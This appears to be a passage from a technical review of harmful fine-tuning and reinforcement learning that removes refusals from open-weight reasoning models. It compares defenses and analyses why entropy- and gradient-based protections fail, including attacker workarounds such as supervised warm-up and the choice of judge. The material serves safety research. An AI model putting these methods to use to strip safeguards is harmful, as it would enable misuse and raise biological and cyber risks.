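After the attack, all three models had almost the same score on HarmBench, and the reasoning model was about nine points lower on StrongREJECT. Its scores rose less than the others' because it was much less safe to begin with. More than a third of its StrongREJECT responses were unsafe before anyone attacked it, so the smaller increase isn't evidence that reasoning protected it. (With the defense that Feng and colleagues propose, both scores stayed near 12 percent.)

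Other researchers have also found weak safeguards in the R1-distilled Qwen-7B, although their figures differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report that it gave harmful responses to 57 percent of HarmBench prompts and 64 percent of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 35 and 4 percent for Qwen3-8B. Russinovich and colleagues measured 66 percent on HarmBench and 36 percent on StrongREJECT for the same distilled model. Its harmful-response rate on HarmBench before fine-tuning therefore ranges from 25 to 66 percent, depending on the prompts and the judge.

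For a broader comparison, the table shows Russinovich and colleagues' eight reasoning models before and after harmful RL with the full set of prompts. Their judge appears to have scored whole responses, including the reasoning, so the rewards were not strictly outcome rewards.

| Model | StrongREJECT before | StrongREJECT after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 34.3 | 64.7 | 78.6 | 77.7 |
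| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 36.3 | 54.2 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 28.9 | 68.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 11.3 | 66.1 | 35.3 | 23.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 25.0 | 64.6 | 54.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 69.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.6 | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.3 |

After fine-tuning, the reasoning models and the instruction-tuned models had almost the same average score on StrongREJECT. The eight reasoning models rose from 20 to 64 percent, and the seven instruction-tuned models in the same study rose from 7 to 63 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, which refused nearly everything at first, finished a few points below the average.

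### Whether reasoning ability survives

Six of the eight models in the table improved their mathematics scores or lost no more than about two points. The other two, the Ministral Reasoning models, lost 12 and 19 points.

However, these tests may not have measured the models' full reasoning ability. Even before the attack, the two Ministral Reasoning models solved only 35 and 55 percent of the grade-school problems, while their instruction-tuned counterparts solved about 85 percent. GPT-OSS-20B scored 49.5 percent on MMLU, but OpenAI reports 80 percent at the model's lowest reasoning setting and 85 percent at its highest. OpenAI also reports that the model solved 92 percent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 79 percent on grade-school problems.

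The test software may have cut the reasoning short, skipped it or failed to find the final answer. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether an attacked model can still work through a long problem. The losses in the Ministral models could also be partly due to changes in format.

Feng and colleagues did not report mathematics scores for their R1-distilled model after the attack. Liu and colleagues found that neither of their reasoning models lost average accuracy, but the hardest test in that average was GSM8K. Wallace and colleagues used a harder test, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that gpt-oss-120b could keep its abilities on benchmarks like this after harmful RL.

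Training in the opposite direction suggests that the outcome may vary between models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to make four reasoning models safer, then tested them on competition mathematics. The R1-distilled Llama-8B's score fell from 47.5 to 37.9 percent. The R1-distilled Qwen-7B's score barely changed, and one of the two Qwen3 models gained almost four points. Such training rewards refusal, so it may affect reasoning differently from harmful RL, but the Llama result shows that GRPO doesn't always preserve performance on difficult problems.

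### Removing refusals and adding skill

OpenAI provides the main evidence on whether further training can also make a model better at dangerous tasks. It tested this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues used harmful RL, which they call anti-refusal training, to show what the model could do once it stopped refusing. They then used capability training to try to make it as skilled as possible in one dangerous field, with one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They compared both versions with the original model and with one that had received only anti-refusal training.

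For biology, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions and data. In early tests, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training in this skill. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

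The goal was to see whether either version would reach High capability under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

### What training added in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. Experts had taken versions of them, although the expert baselines aren't all calculated the same way.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline (%) | Biology version of gpt-oss-120b |
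|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20 | Above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge | Knowledge that people usually get from experience or colleagues | 80 | Below the baseline |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54 | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4 | Below the baseline |

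The original model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them, so the improvement on those questions reflects greater willingness to answer as well as any added skill. The questions in the other three tests are harmless as worded, and the original model rarely refused them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and web browsing. Even with extra training on laboratory procedures, the model scored below the expert baseline on both tests of fixing errors.

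They compared the biology version with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. The trained gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 leads on tacit knowledge as well. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point gap could easily be noise.

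The comparison with other open-weight models was less clear. The biology version beat them on TroubleshootingBench by a statistically significant margin, but so did the original gpt-oss. On the other tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came close to the biology version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the biology version performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

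These comparisons probably overstate how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than its competitors, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same training. An attacker could have improved those models as well.

OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models performed about equally well on biology tests. This reduction therefore seems to have done little to limit gpt-oss's performance, though stricter filtering might do more.

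### What training added in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The original gpt-oss-120b never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The trained version scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model remained a few points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. Without hints, no model succeeded on any of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Web browsing didn't help much. The model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing provided useful information in only 4 percent.

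They also tried supervised training on successful solutions from an earlier internal model, both as written and reworded by gpt-oss to be more like its own text. Neither version improved the results. Letting the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly, and no extra method added more than four percentage points.

By their estimate, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but probably not against a live system without attracting attention.

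### The release decision and later models

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also judged that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, because existing ones already scored nearly as well on most tests. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

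OpenAI had asked METR (an organization that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response to the reviewers' comments, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, a test whose procedures the model could not have seen online.

The study was an unusually thorough attempt to find a model's worst case, but only one team carried it out, and a more persistent attacker might have got further. The team used small specialist datasets and basic software tools, and did not try adding back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests also measured individual steps, often in harmless form, rather than whether someone could cause harm.

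The conclusion depended on the models available in August 2025. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product launched a month earlier, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that small open-weight models might eventually reach that level too. They also pointed out that if developers compare each release with existing models, a series of small increases in danger could each look acceptable but together reach a dangerous level.

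Russinovich and colleagues have since removed refusals from newer open-weight models, including the Ministral 3 models from December 2025, but they measured those models' abilities with general benchmarks and did not train them to be better at biology or hacking. For any later release, the developer or an independent group could provide useful evidence by training the model for harm and then measuring its dangerous skills. Wallace and colleagues note that other developers had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. That rate does not measure what an attacker could train the model to do.

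### What is still unknown about large reasoning models

Apart from gpt-oss-120b and the closed o4-mini, the reasoning models in these experiments have 20 billion parameters or fewer. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. None of these studies reports harmfulness scores after harmful RL for an open-weight reasoning model that uses many more parameters per token.

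There is some reason to expect the attack to work on such models. OpenAI reports that it used the same anti-refusal process to make non-refusing versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent. But it had full access to those models and its own training systems, and it gives no figures for the cost or any loss of ability. An outside attacker would also have to pay to sample many long responses. Feng and colleagues used only one of their four RL algorithms on the R1-distilled model because of the computing power required.

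It is also unclear whether better safety reasoning would make the attack harder. Qwen3-8B's chain of thought increased the effort required, and a larger model with more safety training might increase it further. But GPT-OSS-20B, which had been trained to reason about safety rules, still lost most of its refusals. Testing models of several sizes from one family, with reasoning turned on and off and the same number of samples, would help settle this. Researchers would also need to count how often a model still objects to a request in its reasoning but then fulfills it.

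How much danger harmful RL would expose in a current model is harder to estimate from old results. In the gpt-oss biology tests, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding web access, not from specialist training. A stronger model would have more knowledge and skill that refusals were blocking, so an attacker might get much more from it without teaching it anything new.

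## Why do defenses built for supervised attacks fail against it?

Most defenses against harmful fine-tuning prepare a model for supervised training on harmful answers. Harmful RL doesn't use such answers. Feng and colleagues tested four of these defenses against it, and none gave lasting protection. RL is probably only part of the reason, because many such defenses also fail against supervised attacks that are longer or simpler than their designers planned for.

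The four defenses, RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM, all alter a model before release, so they can be applied to open-weight models. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, and in *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sort fifteen such defenses by which of these two properties they are designed to block. RepNoise and Booster are designed to stop the model from becoming harmful, while CTRAP and SEAM are designed to make it lose its general ability if it does.

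### How the four defenses work

Harmful SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the harmful loss L_h(θ), which is calculated on a fixed set of harmful requests and compliant answers. All four defenses are designed to resist an attacker who follows the gradient of this loss. Each also includes some training meant to keep the released model safe and useful.

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), tries to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), its training objective has three parts. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and another preserves its performance on harmless tasks. The third pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward random noise, layer by layer. If this works, the activations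 carry little information about the harmful text, so fine-tuning has little to recover. Rosati and colleagues present RepNoise as a defense against attackers whose harmful data resembles the defender's own.

Booster simulates the first step of an attack. During training, it calculates where a single harmful update of size η would take the parameters:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_h(θ)

The defense then penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′). For a small step, this drop is about η‖∇L_h(θ)‖², so the penalty favors parameters where the harmful gradient is small and an attacker's first updates reduce the harmful loss only slightly. The penalty doesn't control the gradient at the parameters an attacker reaches after hundreds of updates.

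CTRAP simulates the same kind of update, but trains the model so that, at θ′, it responds to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. The released model, at θ, should still work normally. The trap depends on real attacks moving the parameters in roughly the simulated direction.

SEAM works on gradients directly, without simulating an update. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. One step of harmful SFT changes the ordinary loss by about

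−η g_h · g_b = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, SEAM trains the model to make cos φ as low as possible. When it is negative, every step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss, so the model gets worse at everything else as it learns to comply. SEAM also trains the model on refusals and raises the harmful loss at the outset.

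### How a reinforcement-learning update differs

Harmful RL trains the model on its own responses, which change during training, so the harmful answers the developer collected before release may represent them poorly. It also lowers the probability of refusals that score below the baseline. Harmful SFT does not do this, and none of the four defenses simulates it. SEAM, for example, controls the angle between g_b and the gradient on the collected answers, but an RL update can point in a different direction from that gradient and leave ordinary ability intact.

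Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a defender can simulate SFT because it moves steadily toward fixed answers, while the course of RL is harder to predict. They did not test this explanation separately from the overall result.

### Results under harmful RL

Feng and colleagues applied each defense to Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, then attacked the defended models with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. The defenses' training data and the attack prompts came from the same public dataset, so the defenses probably did not fail because the requests were unfamiliar.

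The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT columns give the percentage of responses that BeaverDam-7B classified as unsafe. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-evil, the test of specialist questions with a stated malicious purpose.

| Defense | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | StrongREJECT before | StrongREJECT after | WMDP-evil after |
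|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 45.00 | 5.75 | 78.59 | 65 |
| RepNoise | 6.00 | 48.50 | 1.92 | 75.40 | 62 |
| CTRAP | 1.00 | 34.50 | 0.00 | 68.69 | 53 |
| Booster | 0.50 | 38.25 | 0.00 | 57.19 | 39 |
| SEAM | 9.75 | 42.50 | 6.07 | 71.88 | 53 |

Before the attack, CTRAP and Booster had made the model refuse almost all harmful requests. After the attack, more than half of its StrongREJECT responses were unsafe, whichever defense was used. RepNoise ended with a higher HarmBench score than no defense at all, but the difference is only 14 of 400 prompts and could easily be chance.

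The other models and algorithms gave much the same picture. Averaged over all twelve combinations, the HarmBench score after the attack was 48 percent without a defense, 49 with RepNoise, 42 with SEAM, 40 with Booster and 38 with CTRAP. On StrongREJECT, the undefended average was 78 percent, and Booster did best with 66. (TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues' own defense, kept HarmBench scores at or below 1.25 percent throughout.)

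Protection against one reinforcement-learning algorithm didn't guarantee protection against another. On Qwen2.5-7B, CTRAP cut the HarmBench score from 46 to 27 percent under RLOO but left it at 43 percent under PPO. An attacker who has the weights can choose the algorithm, so a developer has to plan for the worst result.

Feng and colleagues also tracked harmfulness during training and found that all four defenses lost their protective effect within about 50 steps. A complete attack on one of the undefended models took less than two GPU-hours, so this delay adds little to the compute an attacker needs.

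### What the defenses cost

The defenses also made the models worse before anyone attacked them. The table gives averages over the three models. The last column shows how often the models complied with safe prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal.

| Defense | GSM8K (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 48.2 | 95.3 |
| RepNoise | 63.3 | 40.9 | 46.4 |
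| CTRAP | 59.5 | 26.2 | 80.4 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 32.5 | 72.7 |
| SEAM | 48.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |

The models defended with RepNoise or SEAM refused more than half of the safe prompts. Ministral-8B with SEAM answered only 18 percent of them. Few developers would release such a model, even if the defense worked.

Much of Booster's lower score on WMDP-evil may reflect a less capable model rather than protection against expert misuse. Over the twelve attacks, Booster kept the average score to 30 percent, compared with 54 percent for undefended models, but it had already cut MMLU-Pro accuracy by about a third.

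The comparison may make the rival defenses look worse than they are. Feng and colleagues, who were proposing their own defense, ran every rival at its default settings. SEAM reduced GSM8K accuracy from 89.4 to 36.4 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 81.0 to 66.4 percent on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Such uneven damage suggests that the defaults didn't suit every model, and a team that wanted SEAM to succeed would probably have adjusted them.

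Their comparison also doesn't include harmful SFT on the same defended models, so it can't show whether the defenses would have stopped the attack they were designed for. If the defenses would have failed against SFT too, RL isn't the main reason they failed.

### Longer and simpler supervised attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested how well six defenses, including Booster and CTRAP, hold up as a supervised attack continues. They applied each defense to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They did not test RepNoise or SEAM, and they did not run any RL attacks.

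In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average StrongREJECT score, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose by 0.372, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference by the end, when the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528.

CTRAP also did not reliably trigger the collapse it is designed to cause. On Zephyr-7B, one of the four models, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 at the highest learning rate, while average accuracy on general tests fell from 57 to 50 percent, a real loss but not a collapse. Among the 72 runs, the clearest exception to the defenses' failure was VAA, which kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout but had lowered the model's accuracy from 66 to 43 percent before the attack.

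Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defense protects only the region its designers modeled, such as a small neighborhood of the released parameters or the end of a short simulated attack. With enough training, the model leaves that region. This would explain the failures under RL equally well, without assuming that RL has any special property. Each of their runs used a single random seed, but a pattern across 72 runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

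An obvious remedy is to simulate more of the attack. Tamper-resistance training does this, and its best-known version is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). At each step of the defender's training, TAR runs several updates of a harmful supervised attack and measures whether the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. It then adjusts the original parameters to minimize

E[L_refuse(attack(θ))] + λ L_retain(θ)

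where the average is over several versions of the attack, and L_retain penalizes damage on ordinary text. The protection should therefore extend as far as the simulated attacks do.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested TAR, Booster and five other defenses on three 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the nine attacks used supervised fine-tuning, and none used RL. For each attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without reducing its MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 percent. TAR lowered the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Booster's averages were within 0.04 of the undefended averages on the two models for which they report this comparison.

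Hossain and colleagues also examined a TAR-defended model that TAR's developers released, so poor implementation by outsiders can't explain the result. This model did somewhat better, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18 percent before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model.

They then tested whether the defenses would do better with settings other than the defaults, tuning Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weak attack with few training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Tuning sometimes helped a great deal against that attack, lowering Booster's post-attack score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But against a full-strength supervised attack, both defenses still ended at 0.82 or higher on every model, tuned or not. Tuning did reduce the damage to ability in five of six cases.

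Default settings may therefore have exaggerated the drawbacks that Feng and colleagues measured, but tuning alone would probably not have made Booster work. The tuning experiment did not include RepNoise, CTRAP or SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues used attacks that require no training to raise attack success against models defended with SEAM or TAR from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. They did not test RL. Their explanation is that these defenses make it harder for training to remove refusal but leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

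### Simulating stronger attacks

TAR is expensive because it simulates a new attack for every step of the defense. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs a much longer simulated attack and reuses the result. In each round, it trains a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the parameters, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the original model to minimize

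α L_s(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_s(θ)

where L_s is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to refuse both as it stands and after the attack has shifted its parameters. The whole process took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Longer simulated attacks improved protection up to about 300 steps, after which the gains diminished.

After a supervised attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18 percent with PATCHER, 57 percent with Booster and 56 percent with ordinary safety training. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER lowered the rate from 91 to 56 percent, so the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The protection also depended on the attacker's data. When the attack used one unfamiliar dataset, the success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 71 percent with PATCHER and 76 percent with ordinary safety training.

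TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison, with an attack success rate of 91 percent. The researchers had shortened its training to match the other methods' budgets. Hossain and colleagues had found TAR slightly helpful or neutral. As in Feng and colleagues' study, the developers of a competing defense chose the settings for this comparison.

The PATCHER experiments did not include RL that samples new responses, such as GRPO. The nearest test used DPO, with refusals as the rejected responses. DPO raised the attack success rate above 40 percent, compared with 18 to 27 percent on three benchmarks after the standard supervised attack. During DPO, the model became much less likely to give its own refusals, whereas its loss on safe answers had stayed low in the simulated supervised attacks.

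This is some of the best evidence that the type of attack matters as well as its length. Like DPO, GRPO makes refusals less likely, and a defense trained only against harmful answers may not prevent that. But DPO still trains on supplied answers, so testing with it can't replace testing with GRPO.

### Blocking harmful gradients

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to stop harmful training examples from changing most of the model by adding a fixed layer after its last main layer. For a hidden state h (the activations at one position in the text), every term of the gradient that passes back through this layer contains the factor hW. They construct the matrix W so that hW is zero or close to it for harmful examples the developer has collected. A second fixed layer restores the original output, so the model's responses don't change.

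Requiring an exact zero is too strict for new text, so in practice the layer blocks the gradient whenever the ratio ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖ falls below a threshold.

Supervised attacks didn't change the success rate for either model on any of the three datasets, but in all six cases the developer's collection already covered the attacker's harmful examples. On the hardest dataset, the threshold also blocked 21 percent of safe examples for one model and 31 percent for the other, which would interfere with legitimate fine-tuning. The method also assumes that the attacker can't remove or bypass the added layers, but an ordinary open-weight release doesn't guarantee this.

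The same experiments tested RepNoise against a short supervised attack. With one dataset, it reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 74 to 8 percent, but on Qwen3-14B only from 55 to 53 percent. Several other runs with RepNoise left the model producing nonsense or otherwise badly degraded. These results suggest that RepNoise can work against the kind of attack it was designed for, but not reliably.

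Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested only supervised attacks and say they don't claim protection against other kinds of training. Under GRPO, the layer would have to detect harmful responses that the model had just written and no developer had collected. It would also have to block the gradients from refusals with negative advantages, whose hidden states may not resemble those of harmful answers.

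## Why does the training stall when all responses are alike?

Harmful RL trains the model only on differences in reward among its own responses to a prompt, so a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing. Two defenses try to make all responses to a harmful prompt earn the same reward. Cao's method trains the model to give nearly identical, very short refusals. TokenBuncher, from Feng and colleagues, lowers response entropy.

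Responses are rarely all alike, though, so how well these defenses work depends on how often a response differs from the rest and how that response affects training.

### How often a group contains something to reward

If a model complies with a request with probability p, a group of K independent responses contains at least one compliant response with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Compliance probability p | Groups of 4 with a compliant response (%) | Groups of 16 with a compliant response (%) | Expected number in 3,200 groups of 4 |
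|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 81 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 15 | 126 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.3 |

If each response has a 0.0001 probability of complying, only one in 2,500 groups of four contains a compliant response. A run of 3,200 groups would have a 28 percent chance of never producing one. Larger groups don't solve the attacker's problem, because a group of 16 requires four times as many responses as a group of four. When compliance is this rare, the number of compliant responses depends on the total number sampled, regardless of group size.

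The table assumes that the model is equally likely to comply with every prompt. If the probability of compliance, p, were instead 0.0001 for 99 prompts in 100 and 0.1 for the remaining one, about 12 of 3,200 groups of four would contain a compliant response, and 11 of those would come from the prompts with the higher p. A defense therefore has to work on nearly every prompt an attacker might try, especially since training on one harmful request can weaken refusals of many others.

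The probability of compliance, p, also changes during training. Suppose each group with a compliant response raises p by a fifth. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 would then take about 150 groups, and going from 0.0001 to 0.5 about 15,000. Most of that time is spent waiting for the first few successes. In this simple model, making compliance a hundred times rarer at the start makes the attack take about a hundred times as long, but doesn't make it impossible.

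### A bound on the gradient

Feng and colleagues support their defense with a theorem about the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The attacker's objective is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

where R is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The theorem states that

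‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ C √H

where H is the entropy of the model's responses, averaged over the training prompts. As H approaches zero, so does the gradient. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The reward never exceeds some limit R_max in size.
- The log-ratio of π to π₀ never exceeds some limit κ in size, so the model is still fairly close to where it started.
- A small change in the parameters changes the model's logits (the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities) by at most a factor L.

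The proof treats each complete response as a single option with its own logit. For a softmax, the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the logits is e_y − π, where e_y is a list with a 1 for response y and a 0 for every other response. If the model always writes y, π equals e_y and the gradient is zero.

The gradient of the objective is the average of this difference, weighted by the reward minus the penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such an average is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which gives

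‖∇J with respect to the logits‖ ≤ (R_max + βκ) √(1 − Σ π(y)²)

The sum Σ π(y)² is the probability that two independently sampled responses are identical, so the quantity under the root is the probability that they differ. The next step links this to entropy. Because −log is a convex function, H is at least −log Σ π(y)², and therefore

1 − Σ π(y)² ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

Multiplying by L converts the bound on the logits into a bound on the parameters, and averaging over prompts completes the proof. The constant C is L(R_max + βκ).

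### What the bound leaves open

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. The bound loosens as rewards grow because C includes R_max, whereas Feng and colleagues conclude that learning stalls whatever the size of the reward signal.

It also concerns the entropy of whole responses, while TokenBuncher lowers the average entropy per token, which can be much smaller. A 200-token refusal with an average of 0.005 nats per token has a total entropy of 1 nat, and the inequality above then allows two sampled responses to differ up to 63 percent of the time. Most of that variation might be harmless differences in wording, but the bound doesn't distinguish between a reworded refusal and a compliant answer.

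For a model that either refuses or complies, the true gradient is much smaller than the bound. Suppose the reward is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, with no KL penalty. If the probability of compliance, p, is 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats and the bound on the logit gradient is 0.24, but the actual gradient is 0.014. The actual gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to p, so a defense that makes compliance rare slows the average update more than the theorem guarantees.

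However, individual updates can be large even when the average update is small. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a single compliant response in a group of K gets an advantage of √(K − 1), however unlikely the response was. That is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of 16. The average GRPO update still shrinks with entropy, because the squared advantages in a group average 1 if the rewards differ and 0 if they are all the same. Under GRPO, the rewards therefore usually have no effect on a defended model but occasionally produce a large update toward compliance, rather than moving it there slowly.

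The optimizer can also weaken the effect. Feng and colleagues ran their attacks with a version of Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. If all the gradients shrink by the same factor, Adam's steps stay almost the same size.

The theorem describes only one update at the current policy. If that update makes the responses more varied, the bound on the next one is looser. The second assumption also becomes less plausible as an attack succeeds. For example, when a model's compliance rises from 0.0001 to 0.9, the natural log of the ratio between the new and old values is 9.1.

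### Similar rewards matter more than similar wording

Earlier work gives a more general condition for a stall. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient for a prompt satisfies

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 N γ σ^(2/3)

where V(x) is the expected reward, N is the response length, γ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses. Near-identical responses are a special case, since they nearly always earn the same reward. But the gradient also vanishes if the responses vary in wording and all score the same. The paper considers near-deterministic output unlikely in ordinary language models, which is why a defense has to create it deliberately.

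Razin and colleagues expected this problem when RL is used to reverse something a model already does, as harmful RL does with refusal. Their experiments used ordinary tasks and small, older models. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied across responses, and RL improved rewards on those prompts less than on others.

Poor sampling could also have explained the stall, so RL was tested on small classification tasks where the exact gradient could be calculated without sampling. RL still failed to reach high rewards in a reasonable time when the initial rewards hardly varied, while supervised training reached them quickly.

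They then tried the obvious remedies, each an adjustment to RL, at three settings on a question-answering dataset. The table gives the best result for each adjustment.

| Method | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Standard RL | 0.101 |
| RL with a higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| RL with a higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
| RL with a bonus for entropy | 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then RL | 0.537 |

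Higher temperatures and entropy bonuses make the output more random, but there are so many possible texts that random changes rarely lead to better ones. A short supervised phase works because it shows the model what a good response looks like. On this dataset, a supervised phase with 1 percent of the labeled examples and 40 percent of the usual steps let RL reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after the full phase.

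Any defense that relies only on uniform responses has a serious weakness, because supervised training needs no variation in the model's own output. An attacker who has some harmful answers can train the model on them first to create the variation that RL needs. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time RL needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. If σ is 0.01, 1/σ² is 10,000 and the logarithm of 1/σ is about 4.6.

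Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend the analysis from a single gradient to a whole run. A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself rule out fast learning, because the gradient could grow quickly. They prove that it can't when the reward variance is low, since the higher derivatives of the objective are then small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

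(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This result is closer to what a defender needs, but it guarantees little. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum time only tenfold, although the real delay could be much longer. The proof also assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps. Still, in experiments with sampled gradients on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one pass through the data.

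Reward variance depends on the model and on the judge, which the attacker chooses. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can separate one language model's responses well and another's poorly. By the same logic, a defended model's refusals might all get similar scores from one judge but different scores from another.

Even tiny differences in reward can drive learning in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 produce practically the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Learning stops altogether only if the rewards are equal, or so close that the small constant some implementations add to the denominator is much larger than the standard deviation. But if the judge's scores differ only by noise, the updates will push the model in more or less random directions rather than toward compliance.

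### Entropy during training

Low entropy is a familiar problem in ordinary RL, because the training itself tends to cause it. *The Entropy Mechanism* paper, in full *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), examines eleven models from four families, trained without a KL penalty. After about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent, and the models had already made 76 percent of their eventual improvement. Performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

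R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, improvement stops at b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics for 1,000 steps, which gave them the idea of using up a model's entropy on harmful prompts before an attacker could. But the mathematics model began with varied answers, some of them correct, and became more consistent as it improved. When an attacker starts training a model that nearly always refuses, its responses are already alike and almost none of them comply.

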